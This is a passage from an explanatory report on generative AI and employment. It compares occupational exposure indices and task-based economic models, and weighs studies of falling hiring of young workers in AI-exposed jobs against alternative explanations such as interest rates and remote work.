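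Much of this spread comes from measuring different things. Frey and Osborne asked experts about automation in general, at a time when most people assumed that writing and analysis were safe. The newer, AI-specific indices all tend to score better-paid work as more exposed, so they differ less than the full range suggests, but still enough that a researcher's choice of index matters.

### How quickly the scores date

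When Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks in 2023, the models available through ChatGPT could do little more than exchange text. Researchers still use the 2023 ratings in 2026, when AI agents work through browsers and office software. Observed exposure also depends on those ratings, because it counts only tasks rated E1 or E2. A task that the raters thought impossible for AI counts as zero, even if people now use Claude heavily for it.

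An occupation's score can change a lot when an index is revised. Mouchel and colleagues also produced a version of their index tuned to match records of Claude use. In that version, paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05. These shifts reflect changes in the raters, the instructions and the evidence as well as newer AI. Software now transcribes speech well, so the fall for court reporters probably has more to do with the instructions, which steer raters away from work done in person and in real time, than with what AI can do.

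Gmyrek and colleagues lowered the average score for many clerical jobs between 2023 and 2025 and raised the scores of web developers and database specialists. The clerical scores fell because tasks such as scheduling appointments, some of which they had first scored as high as 0.9, turned out to need more human effort. Their 2025 index describes AI at the start of that year, before the agents of late 2026.

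### Whether scores predict use

If the scores are accurate, people should use AI more for tasks that score high, and they appear to. Anthropic found that 97% of Claude use was for tasks the 2023 study had labelled E1 or E2, and 68% was for E1 tasks alone.

Mouchel and colleagues ran a harder test, calculating how often a score ranks a task with recorded Claude use above one without. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. The 2023 labels reached 0.77 across all tasks, but only 0.54 among tasks already labelled E1 or E2. They are therefore good at identifying tasks for which people don't use AI, but barely help predict which of the remaining tasks people do use it for. The 2026 ratings scored between 0.64 and 0.67 on those remaining tasks, which is better but still weak.

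These two findings are compatible because the 68% measures the volume of use, much of which probably comes from a few very popular tasks, such as writing code, whereas the harder test counts every task once.

The test is biased because the formula makes recorded use depend on the 2023 labels. Mouchel and colleagues therefore also checked the scores against a separate classification of tasks as physical or not, made by researchers who worked with data from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. On this second test, the 2023 labels scored 0.82 and the new ratings scored between 0.87 and 0.92.

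The new ratings also miss some real use. Of the 1,288 tasks in their sample with recorded Claude use, the index tuned to that use still rated 304, nearly a quarter, as E0. Most of these tasks include a little drafting or record-keeping but are mainly other work. People use AI for the paperwork, but it doesn't halve the time for the whole task, so E0 can be correct even where AI use is common.

The scores do better at the level of whole occupations, where the correlation with observed exposure is 0.64 for the 2023 scores and 0.69 for the best of the new ones. Evidence from outside the United States is thinner, but Dwan-O'Reilly reports that the roles in which British businesses say AI has had an effect broadly match the ILO's scores.

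### What a list of tasks leaves out

O*NET and the ILO's list both describe jobs as they are now, but employers may reorganise the work instead of handing AI one task at a time. The ILO gives the example of typewriter mechanics, whose job disappeared because offices stopped using typewriters. A task-by-task score would have rated the job safe, since nobody built a robot to clean typebars and align keys.

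A list of tasks can also leave out important parts of a job. A good paralegal may notice that a date in one document contradicts a letter from months earlier, or know which lawyer needs a second reminder. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may miss skills that a job requires but nobody writes down, and that their analysis would largely fail if tasks describe most work poorly. A score can overstate a job's exposure when it leaves out this unlisted work.

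Even perfect exposure scores would not show whether AI replaces workers or makes them more valuable. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately left this out of their definition of exposure. The index by Felten and colleagues has the same gap, as *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) points out, so researchers who use it need their own theory of how exposure affects pay. The scores also leave out wages and software prices, and a firm has little reason to automate a task if paying someone to do it costs less.

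Observed exposure partly fills the gap, because Anthropic gives automated use up to twice the weight of assisted use. But it measures how people use the software, not what employers do with the time saved. The imaginary paralegal scores 0.30 whether the firm takes on more cases or employs fewer paralegals.

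## When automating tasks costs jobs and when it does not

A firm whose paralegals save time with AI can take on more cases or employ fewer paralegals. The choice depends largely on how much more its clients buy when the work gets cheaper, and on which tasks people still have to do. Economists worked most of this out by studying earlier machines, and they disagree about how well it applies to AI.

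### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Much of the research starts from the model that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe in *Automation and New Tasks*. They treat production as a range of tasks, and for each task firms use people or machines, whichever costs less. Number the tasks from $N-1$ to $N$, so that the range always has a length of 1. Machines do the tasks up to a threshold $I$, and people do the rest. In the simplest version, where firms spend equally on every task, workers receive the fraction $N-I$ of the value of output:

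$$W L = (N - I) \times Y$$

$W$ is the average wage, $L$ is the number of workers and $Y$ is the value of output, so $WL$ is total pay. When machines take over a task, $I$ rises and workers' share of output shrinks, which is the displacement effect. Output also rises because production has become cheaper, and this productivity effect pushes total pay up. New tasks that people do better than machines raise $N$ and increase workers' share again, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect.

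Suppose people do 60 of the 100 tasks in an economy, and machines take over six of those 60. Workers' share of output falls from 60% to 54%, so their total pay falls unless output grows by more than 11%. If the machines are only 5% cheaper than the people they replace, output grows by about 0.3% and total pay falls by almost 10%. If the machines cost a tenth as much as people, output grows by roughly 15% and total pay rises by about 3%.

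A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a person can hurt workers more than one that is far cheaper, because it takes over the same tasks but adds almost nothing to output. Economists call this "so-so automation". *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a paper for the American think tank Carnegie, gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one attendant. Output per worker rises, but employment falls unless the shop sells a great deal more.

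Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to work out why American employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades than before. They found that displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks appeared less often and productivity grew more slowly.

New tasks have created many jobs in the long run. About 60% of American workers in 2018 had job specialities that did not exist in 1940, according to Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*. New work also tends to pay more because few people yet have the expertise it requires, as MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* explains. But the people who lose jobs to automation are usually not the ones who get the new jobs. Few displaced factory workers became programmers, for example. It is also hard to say which jobs AI will create. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues knew of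 no academic study that tried to predict new occupations systematically, so expectations of new work rest mostly on history.

The basic model also compares the economy only before and after a change, so displaced workers in the model find other work at once, perhaps at lower pay. In practice, many spend time unemployed, and those who change occupation can push down pay in the one they enter.

### How much more customers buy

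Within a single industry, the size of the productivity effect depends on demand elasticity, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose 100 paralegals do nothing but draft wills, and AI removes 30% of the labour in each will. If the price also falls by 30% and the elasticity is $e$, customers buy $0.7^{-e}$ times as many wills. Each will needs 0.7 times as much labour, so employment, as a fraction of what it was, becomes:

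$$0.7 \times 0.7^{-e} = 0.7^{\,1-e}$$

This calculation assumes that labour is the only cost of a will and that firms pass the whole saving on to customers, and neither is likely to be quite true. If labour makes up only half the price, or if firms keep half the saving, the price falls by 15% instead of 30%.

| Demand elasticity | Extra wills sold if price falls 30% | Change in jobs if price falls 30% | Change in jobs if price falls 15% |
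|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +20% | −16% | −24% |
| 1 | +43% | 0% | −18% |
| 2 | +104% | +43% | −3% |

With a full price cut, a demand elasticity of 1 keeps all 100 paralegals in work, and at 2 the industry needs 143. If the price falls by only 15%, jobs disappear at all three elasticities, and it would take an elasticity of about 2.2 to keep all 100. Whether cheaper work creates jobs therefore depends partly on what customers want, how much firms compete, and what other costs they have.

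If firms keep the savings from automation as profit, their owners will spend or invest the money, which may create jobs in other industries. Those who expect AI to be good for workers think much of it will be spent on things people prefer to get from other people, such as therapy, hospitality and crafts. Pessimists expect AI companies and their customers to spend much of it on more automation.

Tawil quotes the economist David Autor's view that demand for healthcare, education and computer code appears almost limitless. Tawil is less sure about law, and doubts that firms would go to court twice as often if legal services cost half as much, as an elasticity of 1 would roughly require. When demand is inelastic, workers can lose their jobs on a large scale. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, farm productivity grew so much faster than demand for food that farm employment collapsed.

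An industry's elasticity can also change over time. People bought far more cotton cloth when it first became cheap, but most households eventually have enough of any product. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite research by the economist James Bessen showing that as households get richer, they want more healthcare but not many more cars or fridges.

Some firms add jobs when they automate. Tawil cites a study of Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 and increased employment by 23%, as they used the new machines to make new products. These firms may have taken some business from rivals that did not automate, so employment in the industry as a whole could have grown less or even fallen.

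### Which tasks disappear

The elasticity calculation treats all hours of labour as the same. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, look at whether automation removes the hard parts of a job or the easy ones. They assume that everyone in an occupation must be able to do every task that machines do not, so the hardest remaining task determines who can get the job.

Two American clerical occupations show the difference. Both involved a lot of routine work that computers could take over:

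| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks to reconcile accounts and solve problems. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and pay rose by 39% while the number of jobs fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, handheld scanners and stock systems took over the tracking and pricing calculations that had required training. The remaining work was mostly counting and stocking, which many more people could do. The number of inventory clerks rose by 175% and their pay fell by 13%.

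To check whether this pattern was general, Autor and Thompson studied 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. They scored each task's expertise by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18% and its employment tended to fall. Apart from this effect, employment tended to rise in occupations that gained tasks and fall in those that lost them.

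The number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because bookkeeping became so cheap that firms had all they wanted and needed fewer clerks to produce it. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this possibility, which their model rules out by assuming an elasticity above 1. But weaker demand alone should have lowered clerks' pay too. The growth of online shopping must explain some of the increase in inventory clerks, but higher demand alone would have raised their pay. In both cases, the change in who could do the job seems to be at least part of the explanation.

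An exposure score can therefore mislead, because it counts how many tasks AI could do but not how much expertise they require. In an example from slides for a course at MIT (2026), two occupations each lose 25% of their tasks to automation. Employment rises and pay stays flat or falls if the automated tasks are the expert ones, while pay rises and employment stays flat or falls if they are the inexpert ones.

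The same task can also be hard in one job and easy in another. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but a large part of an editorial assistant's expertise. If AI takes over proofreading, the professor saves time, but the assistant loses some of the expertise they were hired for.

By this reasoning, Autor and Thompson expect that doctors' pay may fall if AI software can diagnose complex conditions. Nurse practitioners, who have advanced training but often aren't allowed to make such diagnoses, could take on more work and earn more. Many places would have to change their laws to allow this, and doctors' associations would probably resist.

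### The last task that needs a person

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that American hospitals are now short of radiologists. AI has become common in the field, and the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 imaging products that the regulator has cleared. But besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, explain them to colleagues and sign the reports. Radiology is therefore good evidence that AI can automate tasks without ending a job. It is weaker evidence that AI created the shortage, because an ageing population accounts for some of the demand.

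Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs* that most jobs are bundles of tasks that somebody has to do together. Owens (2026) reports in *Take the messy job* that they expect the messiest jobs to survive, rather than the hardest.

When AI automates part of a job, the tasks that still need a person limit how much gets done, and the person's time becomes more valuable as the other tasks get cheaper. Suppose a paralegal spends eight hours on each case, six on research and two on checking the filing and talking to the client. If AI does the research, the paralegal can finish four cases in eight hours. If clients still pay the same for each case, an hour of the paralegal's time brings in four times as much money.

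The office also needs only a quarter as many paralegals unless it gets four times as many cases. Under the bottleneck argument, a job would still exist and might pay better, but the number of people employed in it depends on demand.

The argument fails once AI can do the last essential task well enough. Hand-loom weavers did well while weaving was the step that machines could not do, and the power loom ended that. For a short period in chess and Go, a person working with a computer could beat either one alone, but the computers improved and soon did better without the person. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson suggest that customer service may be going the same way. A worker's pay could rise with each task that AI takes over until it takes the last one, so rising pay in a heavily automated job is not good evidence that the job is safe.

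The argument can also fail at an earlier step. If the remaining task is easy to separate from the rest, a firm can give it to a few people, as when one attendant watches four kiosks. If the task needs little skill, many people can do it. Inventory clerks still count and stock shelves by hand, but their pay fell.

The tasks in a job can be harder to separate than they seem. Tawil describes a financial manager who could let AI build financial models and make only the investment decisions. In practice, the manager may want to work through the model to understand its assumptions, or keep an analyst who can answer questions about it.

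AI's mistakes can create a bottleneck too. If AI is right 99% of the time but nobody knows which answers are wrong, someone may have to check every answer. That job lasts only as long as mistakes are common or serious enough to justify the checking.

### Why beginners may lose work first

Codified knowledge is what people have written down, such as laws, textbooks, manuals and published computer code. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing a job and cannot fully put into words, such as how to tell that a client is holding something back. A new paralegal has mostly codified knowledge, and generative AI is trained on far more of it than any student could read. An experienced paralegal also has years of tacit knowledge, much of it about particular clients, judges and colleagues.

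Autor and Thompson make a similar argument about software engineers. AI takes over senior engineers' easier work, such as standard code and routine debugging, and leaves them more time for design, but writing code that works was the main thing junior engineers had to offer.

Their framework predicts that starting pay for junior engineers will fall, and that their number may rise, as people with less technical training enter the field. But SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, reports that in the United States employment has fallen for young workers in some occupations exposed to AI, while it has held steady or grown for their older colleagues. One possible reason is that employers are reluctant to cut starting salaries, so they hire fewer people instead.

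Tacit knowledge may not protect experienced workers for long. In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that people know more than they can tell. That gap long limited what programmers could automate, but Autor and Thompson think AI has arguably overcome it. If so, experience protects workers best when what they have learned is not recorded anywhere. For example, a company may have thousands of transcripts of customer complaints that AI can learn from, but no record of why its largest client nearly left last year.

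Current models also do not learn from each piece of feedback the way a new employee does. The commentator Dwarkesh Patel, whom Tawil cites, thinks this keeps them from gaining the tacit knowledge that many jobs need.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that in controlled experiments on simple tasks, inexperienced workers usually gained the most from AI. An employer might therefore hire beginners, who now do better work for the same pay. But some of the gain may come from people pasting in AI's answers unchanged, in which case the employer might use the AI instead of hiring a beginner.

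If many firms do this, each hoping to hire people trained elsewhere, they will eventually run short of experienced staff. Autor and Thompson expect schools and employers to develop substitutes for lost junior jobs, similar to medical residencies, apprenticeships and flight simulators. Until they do, the loss of those jobs hurts people trying to start a career.

### The alarmed, the patient and the excited

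Tawil sorts the wider debate into three camps. Their forecasts are far apart, but the differences come down to a few assumptions:

| Camp | Can AI do whole office jobs? | Will new demand make up for lost work? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Yes, in most white-collar professions | No, or not soon enough | About ten years or less |
| Patient | Not reliably for at least the next decade | Partly, as jobs change gradually | Several decades |
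| Excited | Members disagree | Yes, or it can with the right policies | Members disagree |

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks technology never destroys jobs overall. Many optimistic investors agree with people like Amodei that AI will soon be very capable, but disagree about demand, because they expect cheaper services, richer customers and new businesses to create more work than AI removes.

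Their main evidence is that this usually happened before. But the industrial revolution offers little comfort to anyone who needs a job now, because working-class living standards took five decades to begin rising, according to Autor and Thompson.

Tawil also counts Autor among the excited, as someone who thinks good results are possible but not assured. Autor disagrees with the alarmed mostly about substitution. If most jobs keep some tasks that are hard to automate, AI will make many workers more valuable; otherwise, the bottleneck argument fails.

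Tests of AI on real work give mixed results. OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks that took professionals an average of seven hours. Expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as equal to or better than a professional's 83% of the time. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that would take a person several days, and the best system that month matched the human standard on about 4% of them. These projects are longer and more complicated than GDPval's tasks, which probably explains much of the gap. Companies have released stronger models since, so both figures are likely to be out of date.

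People who are alarmed about AI and those who are more patient disagree mostly about how fast it will change work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the change will be slow in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Factories took more than forty years to make full use of electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

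Part of the case for patience was that AI could not do long, complicated tasks reliably, which has become harder to defend as the models improve. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) do not rely on that claim in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. They want people to ask how trials could safely be faster, instead of treating the delay as the end of the discussion.

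They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

The strongest reply from people worried about job losses is that new companies do not have to reorganise. A firm that starts out with AI and few staff can undercut older rivals and take their customers, however slowly those rivals change. In an experiment that Tawil cites, start-ups randomly chosen for training in uses of AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. But early-stage companies are small and flexible, and a hospital or a bank would be much harder to replace. People have also taken up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet, but many of them use a chatbot in a job that has otherwise stayed the same.

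The speed of automation affects how many people are dismissed, even when the final number of jobs is the same. Suppose demand is inelastic and only 84 of the 100 paralegal jobs drafting wills will remain. If a career lasts 40 years, two or three of the paralegals retire each year. Over 20 years about 50 would retire, so firms could reach 84 without dismissing anyone. If the change took two years, only about five would retire and firms would dismiss eleven. Even with the slower change, firms would hire fewer new paralegals over the 20 years, 34 instead of 50.

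## Hiring of young workers in exposed jobs

Researchers can see a fall in the hiring of beginners only in records that give workers' ages and occupations, not in layoff figures. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the most discussed American study of this kind, uses payroll data. Its latest version, from August 2026, estimates that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of young people in other jobs. The three Stanford economists describe this as an early warning sign and do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

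### The payroll records

ADP, an American payroll company, serves firms that together employ over 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only the firms that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that firms joining ADP would not be counted as new hiring. This left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. The sample overrepresents large employers and manufacturers, and includes few firms with under ten staff.

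The researchers sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, using the beta scores that GPT-4 produced for Eloundou and colleagues. The least exposed fifth consists largely of manual, cleaning and healthcare jobs. In November 2022, about 57% of the young workers in the sample were in the two most exposed fifths. If the sample had contained exactly 1,000 young workers, their numbers would have changed like this:

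| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 570 | 507 | −11% |
| Other three fifths | 430 | 473 | +10% |
| All | 1,000 | 980 | −2% |

If the exposed group had also grown by 10%, it would now have 627 workers instead of 507, a shortfall of 120 workers, or 19%. Only about half of the shortfall is an actual fall in jobs, from 570 to 507. The other half is growth that did not happen, and it counts as a loss only if young programmers and clerks would otherwise have gained jobs as fast as young cleaners and care workers.

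### From 13% to 16% to 19%

The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), from August 2025, gave a headline figure of 13% for the gap, and the November version raised it to 16%. The two figures come from different methods, so the increase does not show that the gap widened.

The two earlier figures came from a regression that compares exposed and less exposed jobs inside the same firm in the same month. It therefore ignores changes that affect the whole firm, such as a hiring freeze caused by falling sales. The 2026 version leads with the comparison in the table, which uses no statistical model. By that measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, more slowly than the headlines suggest.

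The within-firm estimate for the most exposed jobs has shrunk since the researchers improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and filled in some missing occupations (about 30% of the records lack a job title). When they reran the August 2025 method on the new data, the estimate for the most exposed fifth shrank from −11.7 to −5.3 log points, which are close to percentages for small changes. The new figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth went from −10.5 to −12.8 and is still distinguishable from zero. With looser rules about which firms to include, both groups show statistically distinguishable falls, of 6.8 and 11.3 log points respectively.

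So young workers in exposed jobs have lost ground even compared with their colleagues in the same firm, but by less than 19%. The most exposed jobs also did better in this test than the next most exposed group, which does not fit well with an explanation based on AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary for general readers, that the sensitivity of these estimates raises legitimate questions about how much of the gap AI caused.

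### Who lost ground, and how

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The gap was 5 points for people aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 30, and none of the gaps for these older groups was statistically clear. Across all ages, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth, so there is no sign of job loss across the whole economy.

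Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright. Employment of the youngest workers fell by about 10% more in occupations where the share of Claude conversations in which users handed over the task was one standard deviation higher. The effect was under 4% for people in their late twenties and shrank further with age. In occupations where people mostly got help from AI, young workers' employment showed no such fall, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence about how AI might be causing the gap.

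The gap came from hiring. Since 2022 American employers have hired fewer people and lost fewer people, in exposed and unexposed jobs alike, but hiring of young people fell further in the exposed jobs. The departure rate of young people fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised it.

Pay hardly changed, and young recruits' starting salaries had no obvious relationship with exposure, even though Autor and Thompson's reasoning suggests that beginners' pay should fall when AI takes over the skill they were hired for. ADP's figures cover only base pay, so they would miss cuts to bonuses or share awards, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

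The result barely changes when all computer occupations are left out, including software developers, the usual example of young people losing out to AI. The fall was sharpest in the states where people use Claude most, at about 19% for the most exposed fifth. This is consistent with AI being the cause, but those states may differ in other ways.

### The fall that began before ChatGPT

In a second sample, which goes back to 2018, young workers' position in exposed jobs was already getting worse before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, office workers could keep working from home while restaurants and shops closed. By mid-2020, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of jobs had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth. Their relative employment then fell by about 30 points over six years.

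Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the first 13 points of the fall only reversed the pandemic boom, returning the exposed jobs to about their 2018–2019 position by November 2022. If the fall had been only a reversal of the boom, it would have stopped there, but it continued for another 17 points.

This is a good argument against the pandemic boom as the full explanation, but a weaker argument that AI is the cause. The relative decline averaged about 0.45 points a month between mid-2020 and ChatGPT's release and about 0.4 points a month afterwards, so it did not speed up. A slow change that began around 2020, such as the spread of remote work, could have produced the same decline.

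### Education

The gap shrinks from 18 points to 9 when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, and the smaller gap is only weakly significant. In the sample that starts in 2021, the gap shrinks from 19 points to 6 and is no longer clear.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may hurt workers because of their education, since it is best at the codified knowledge that colleges teach. If so, controlling for education removes part of the effect of AI. They treat the estimates with and without the control as the ends of a range. The range is hard to narrow because education and exposure overlap. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

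The evidence is mixed when occupations are split by the share of workers with degrees. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment of workers up to age 30 fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, so something other than a weak market for graduates must be hurting young clerks. Where more than 70% have degrees, employment of young people fell overall and exposure made much less difference, which suggests that something is hurting graduates in general.

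The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* uses similar evidence to argue against AI as the cause of rising unemployment among young Americans. Unemployment has risen over the last three years among those with and without degrees, though those without are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. The think tank also points out that 85% of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years. But an occupation can grow while hiring fewer beginners, which is roughly what happened in the ADP firms.

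### The smaller gap in national surveys

ADP's clients may not be typical, so the researchers compared the ADP data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. From 2022 to 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP data, but only 2.2 points behind in the survey, a figure compatible with no gap.

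Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, where the gap is 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. The sources disagree most in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs for young people fell 7 points behind in the ADP firms but moved 24 points ahead in the survey. Part of the difference may come from a 2024 change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey's answers. Without weights, the survey's overall gap doubles to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's.

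The reply supports the finding for offices but does not support 19% as a national figure. Professional services, information and finance employ 34% of young workers in the ADP sample but about 22% nationally, so the sample overweights the industries with the largest gap. Young people the large ADP firms did not hire may also have found similar work at smaller firms, hospitals or schools.

### Tucker's census data

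Another American study uses government records that match employees to employers, so it doesn't depend on ADP's client list. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares 22- to 24-year-olds in the industries most exposed to AI with those in other industries in each state. Employment in this age group fell by 12.4% in the most exposed industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed ones. The main cause was a drop in hiring, and the pattern appeared in most sectors of the economy.

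By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but that rate is new hires divided by the number of workers. Exposed industries employed fewer young people by then, so fewer hires were enough to produce a near-normal rate.

Tucker also found signs that the trends shifted around the start of the pandemic. The records list each worker's industry but not their occupation, so a young security guard at a bank counts as exposed along with a young analyst there.

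In Tucker's event studies, hiring began to fall as soon as ChatGPT came out. That is suspiciously early, because in early 2023 the software was weak and few firms had organised any work around it. Either employers cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do, or something else that happened at about the same time caused the fall.

### Interest rates and remote work

Rising interest rates are the obvious alternative explanation. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Millet (2026), in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, argue that this increase, the sharpest in four decades, explains the pattern better than AI. When borrowing becomes expensive, firms postpone expansion. People who already have jobs mostly keep them, but people leaving college depend entirely on new vacancies, and many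 of the jobs they want are exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explain the gap by adding a measure of how strongly each occupation responds to them. The gap for the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 points. Occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. But the measure comes from the years before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate rise affected software firms or consultancies. The timing is stronger evidence, because the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. They also found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree, where fewer people are waiting for a first job after college.

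Tucker estimated that changes in interest rates explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment by mid-2025, or about 3 of the 12 points. Interest rates are therefore probably a minor part of the explanation.

Remote work is a harder explanation to dismiss. Managers may be reluctant to hire beginners whom they can't train in person, and jobs that people can do from home are often exposed to AI. In a 2026 study of online career profiles and job advertisements, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring mostly disappeared once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on ADP data, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of junior hires, and remote work lost its effect. The same method gave opposite answers in different data, so neither result settles the question.

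### Similar falls in earlier recessions

If today's exposed industries had also shed young workers in past slumps, AI would be a less necessary explanation. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked this with the Census records that Tucker used. They compared the change for 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries with the change for those in other industries, then subtracted the same comparison for 35- to 44-year-olds. This removes anything that affects all ages in an industry equally. The table gives changes in employment in log points, for the 21 states with records throughout:

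| | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–2009 recession and aftermath | 2022 to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Relative fall for young workers in exposed industries | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The relative fall was about the same size in all three periods, and ChatGPT could not have caused the first two. Young workers in these industries seem to suffer more than others whenever firms become cautious, so a gap of this size does not show that AI is the cause.

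However, in both earlier periods the exposed industries also lost older workers, whereas this time their employment of older workers held up or grew slightly. Meng and Chen also measured the gap in 30 three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the recession, and it was nearly always between −8.4 and +8.3 log points. Since 2022 young workers have had a recession-sized setback while total employment grew. AI could explain that, and so could a long hiring slowdown without a recession.

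As another check, Meng and Chen assigned the exposure labels to industries at random within each broad sector. This produced a gap as large as the real one about 12% of the time, so differences between sectors may account for much of the result.

The evidence that young workers are losing ground in exposed jobs because of fewer hires, rather than more departures, depends on how researchers count short jobs. Someone who starts and leaves within the same quarter can count as one hire and one departure, or as neither. If researchers leave these people out, weaker hiring accounts for about 60% of the net loss from hiring and departures. If they include them, it accounts for about 20%, and departures make up the rest. The total loss is the same either way. These figures are imprecise, but part of the loss may fall on young people who already had a job.

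The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, gives weaker support. Up to June 2025 it showed almost no relative fall in employment for young people in exposed occupations, but it had too few young respondents to reliably detect a gap smaller than about 11 log points. From July 2025 to September 2026 the gap was 12.7 log points. The number of young people in exposed jobs had hardly changed, while the numbers of young people in other jobs and older people in exposed jobs had both grown by about 8 or 9%. When Meng and Chen weighted every combination of occupation and state equally, the gap shrank to 2 log points and was no longer clear.

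### Firms that adopt AI

All of these studies infer AI's effect from the kind of work people do. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked instead at which firms use it. The two Harvard economists used LinkedIn career histories for about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job for somebody to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These made up under 4% of the firms in the sample but employed about 16% of the workers.

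Junior employment at firms that adopted AI moved in parallel with junior employment at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, while senior employment kept growing. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm gave about the same result, which rules out a shock that hit everyone in the firm equally. Junior employment in highly exposed occupations fell by a further 7% relative to other junior jobs. Most of the decline came from slower hiring, and fewer juniors left their firms.

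Hosseini and Lichtinger also aligned firms by the date of their first such advertisement. In the two years before it, adopters did not differ clearly from other firms. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after it and was 8% lower after two years. Tasks that AI can do also became rarer in adopters' advertisements for junior posts. Junior employment at these firms had responded no differently to past changes in interest rates, which further weakens the argument that interest rates caused the decline.

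This method comes closer to showing cause than comparisons of occupations do, but firms choose when to adopt AI. A company that has already decided to employ fewer juniors may hire an AI specialist as part of that plan. The method also misses firms whose employees use chatbots without an official project, which should make the measured gap too small.

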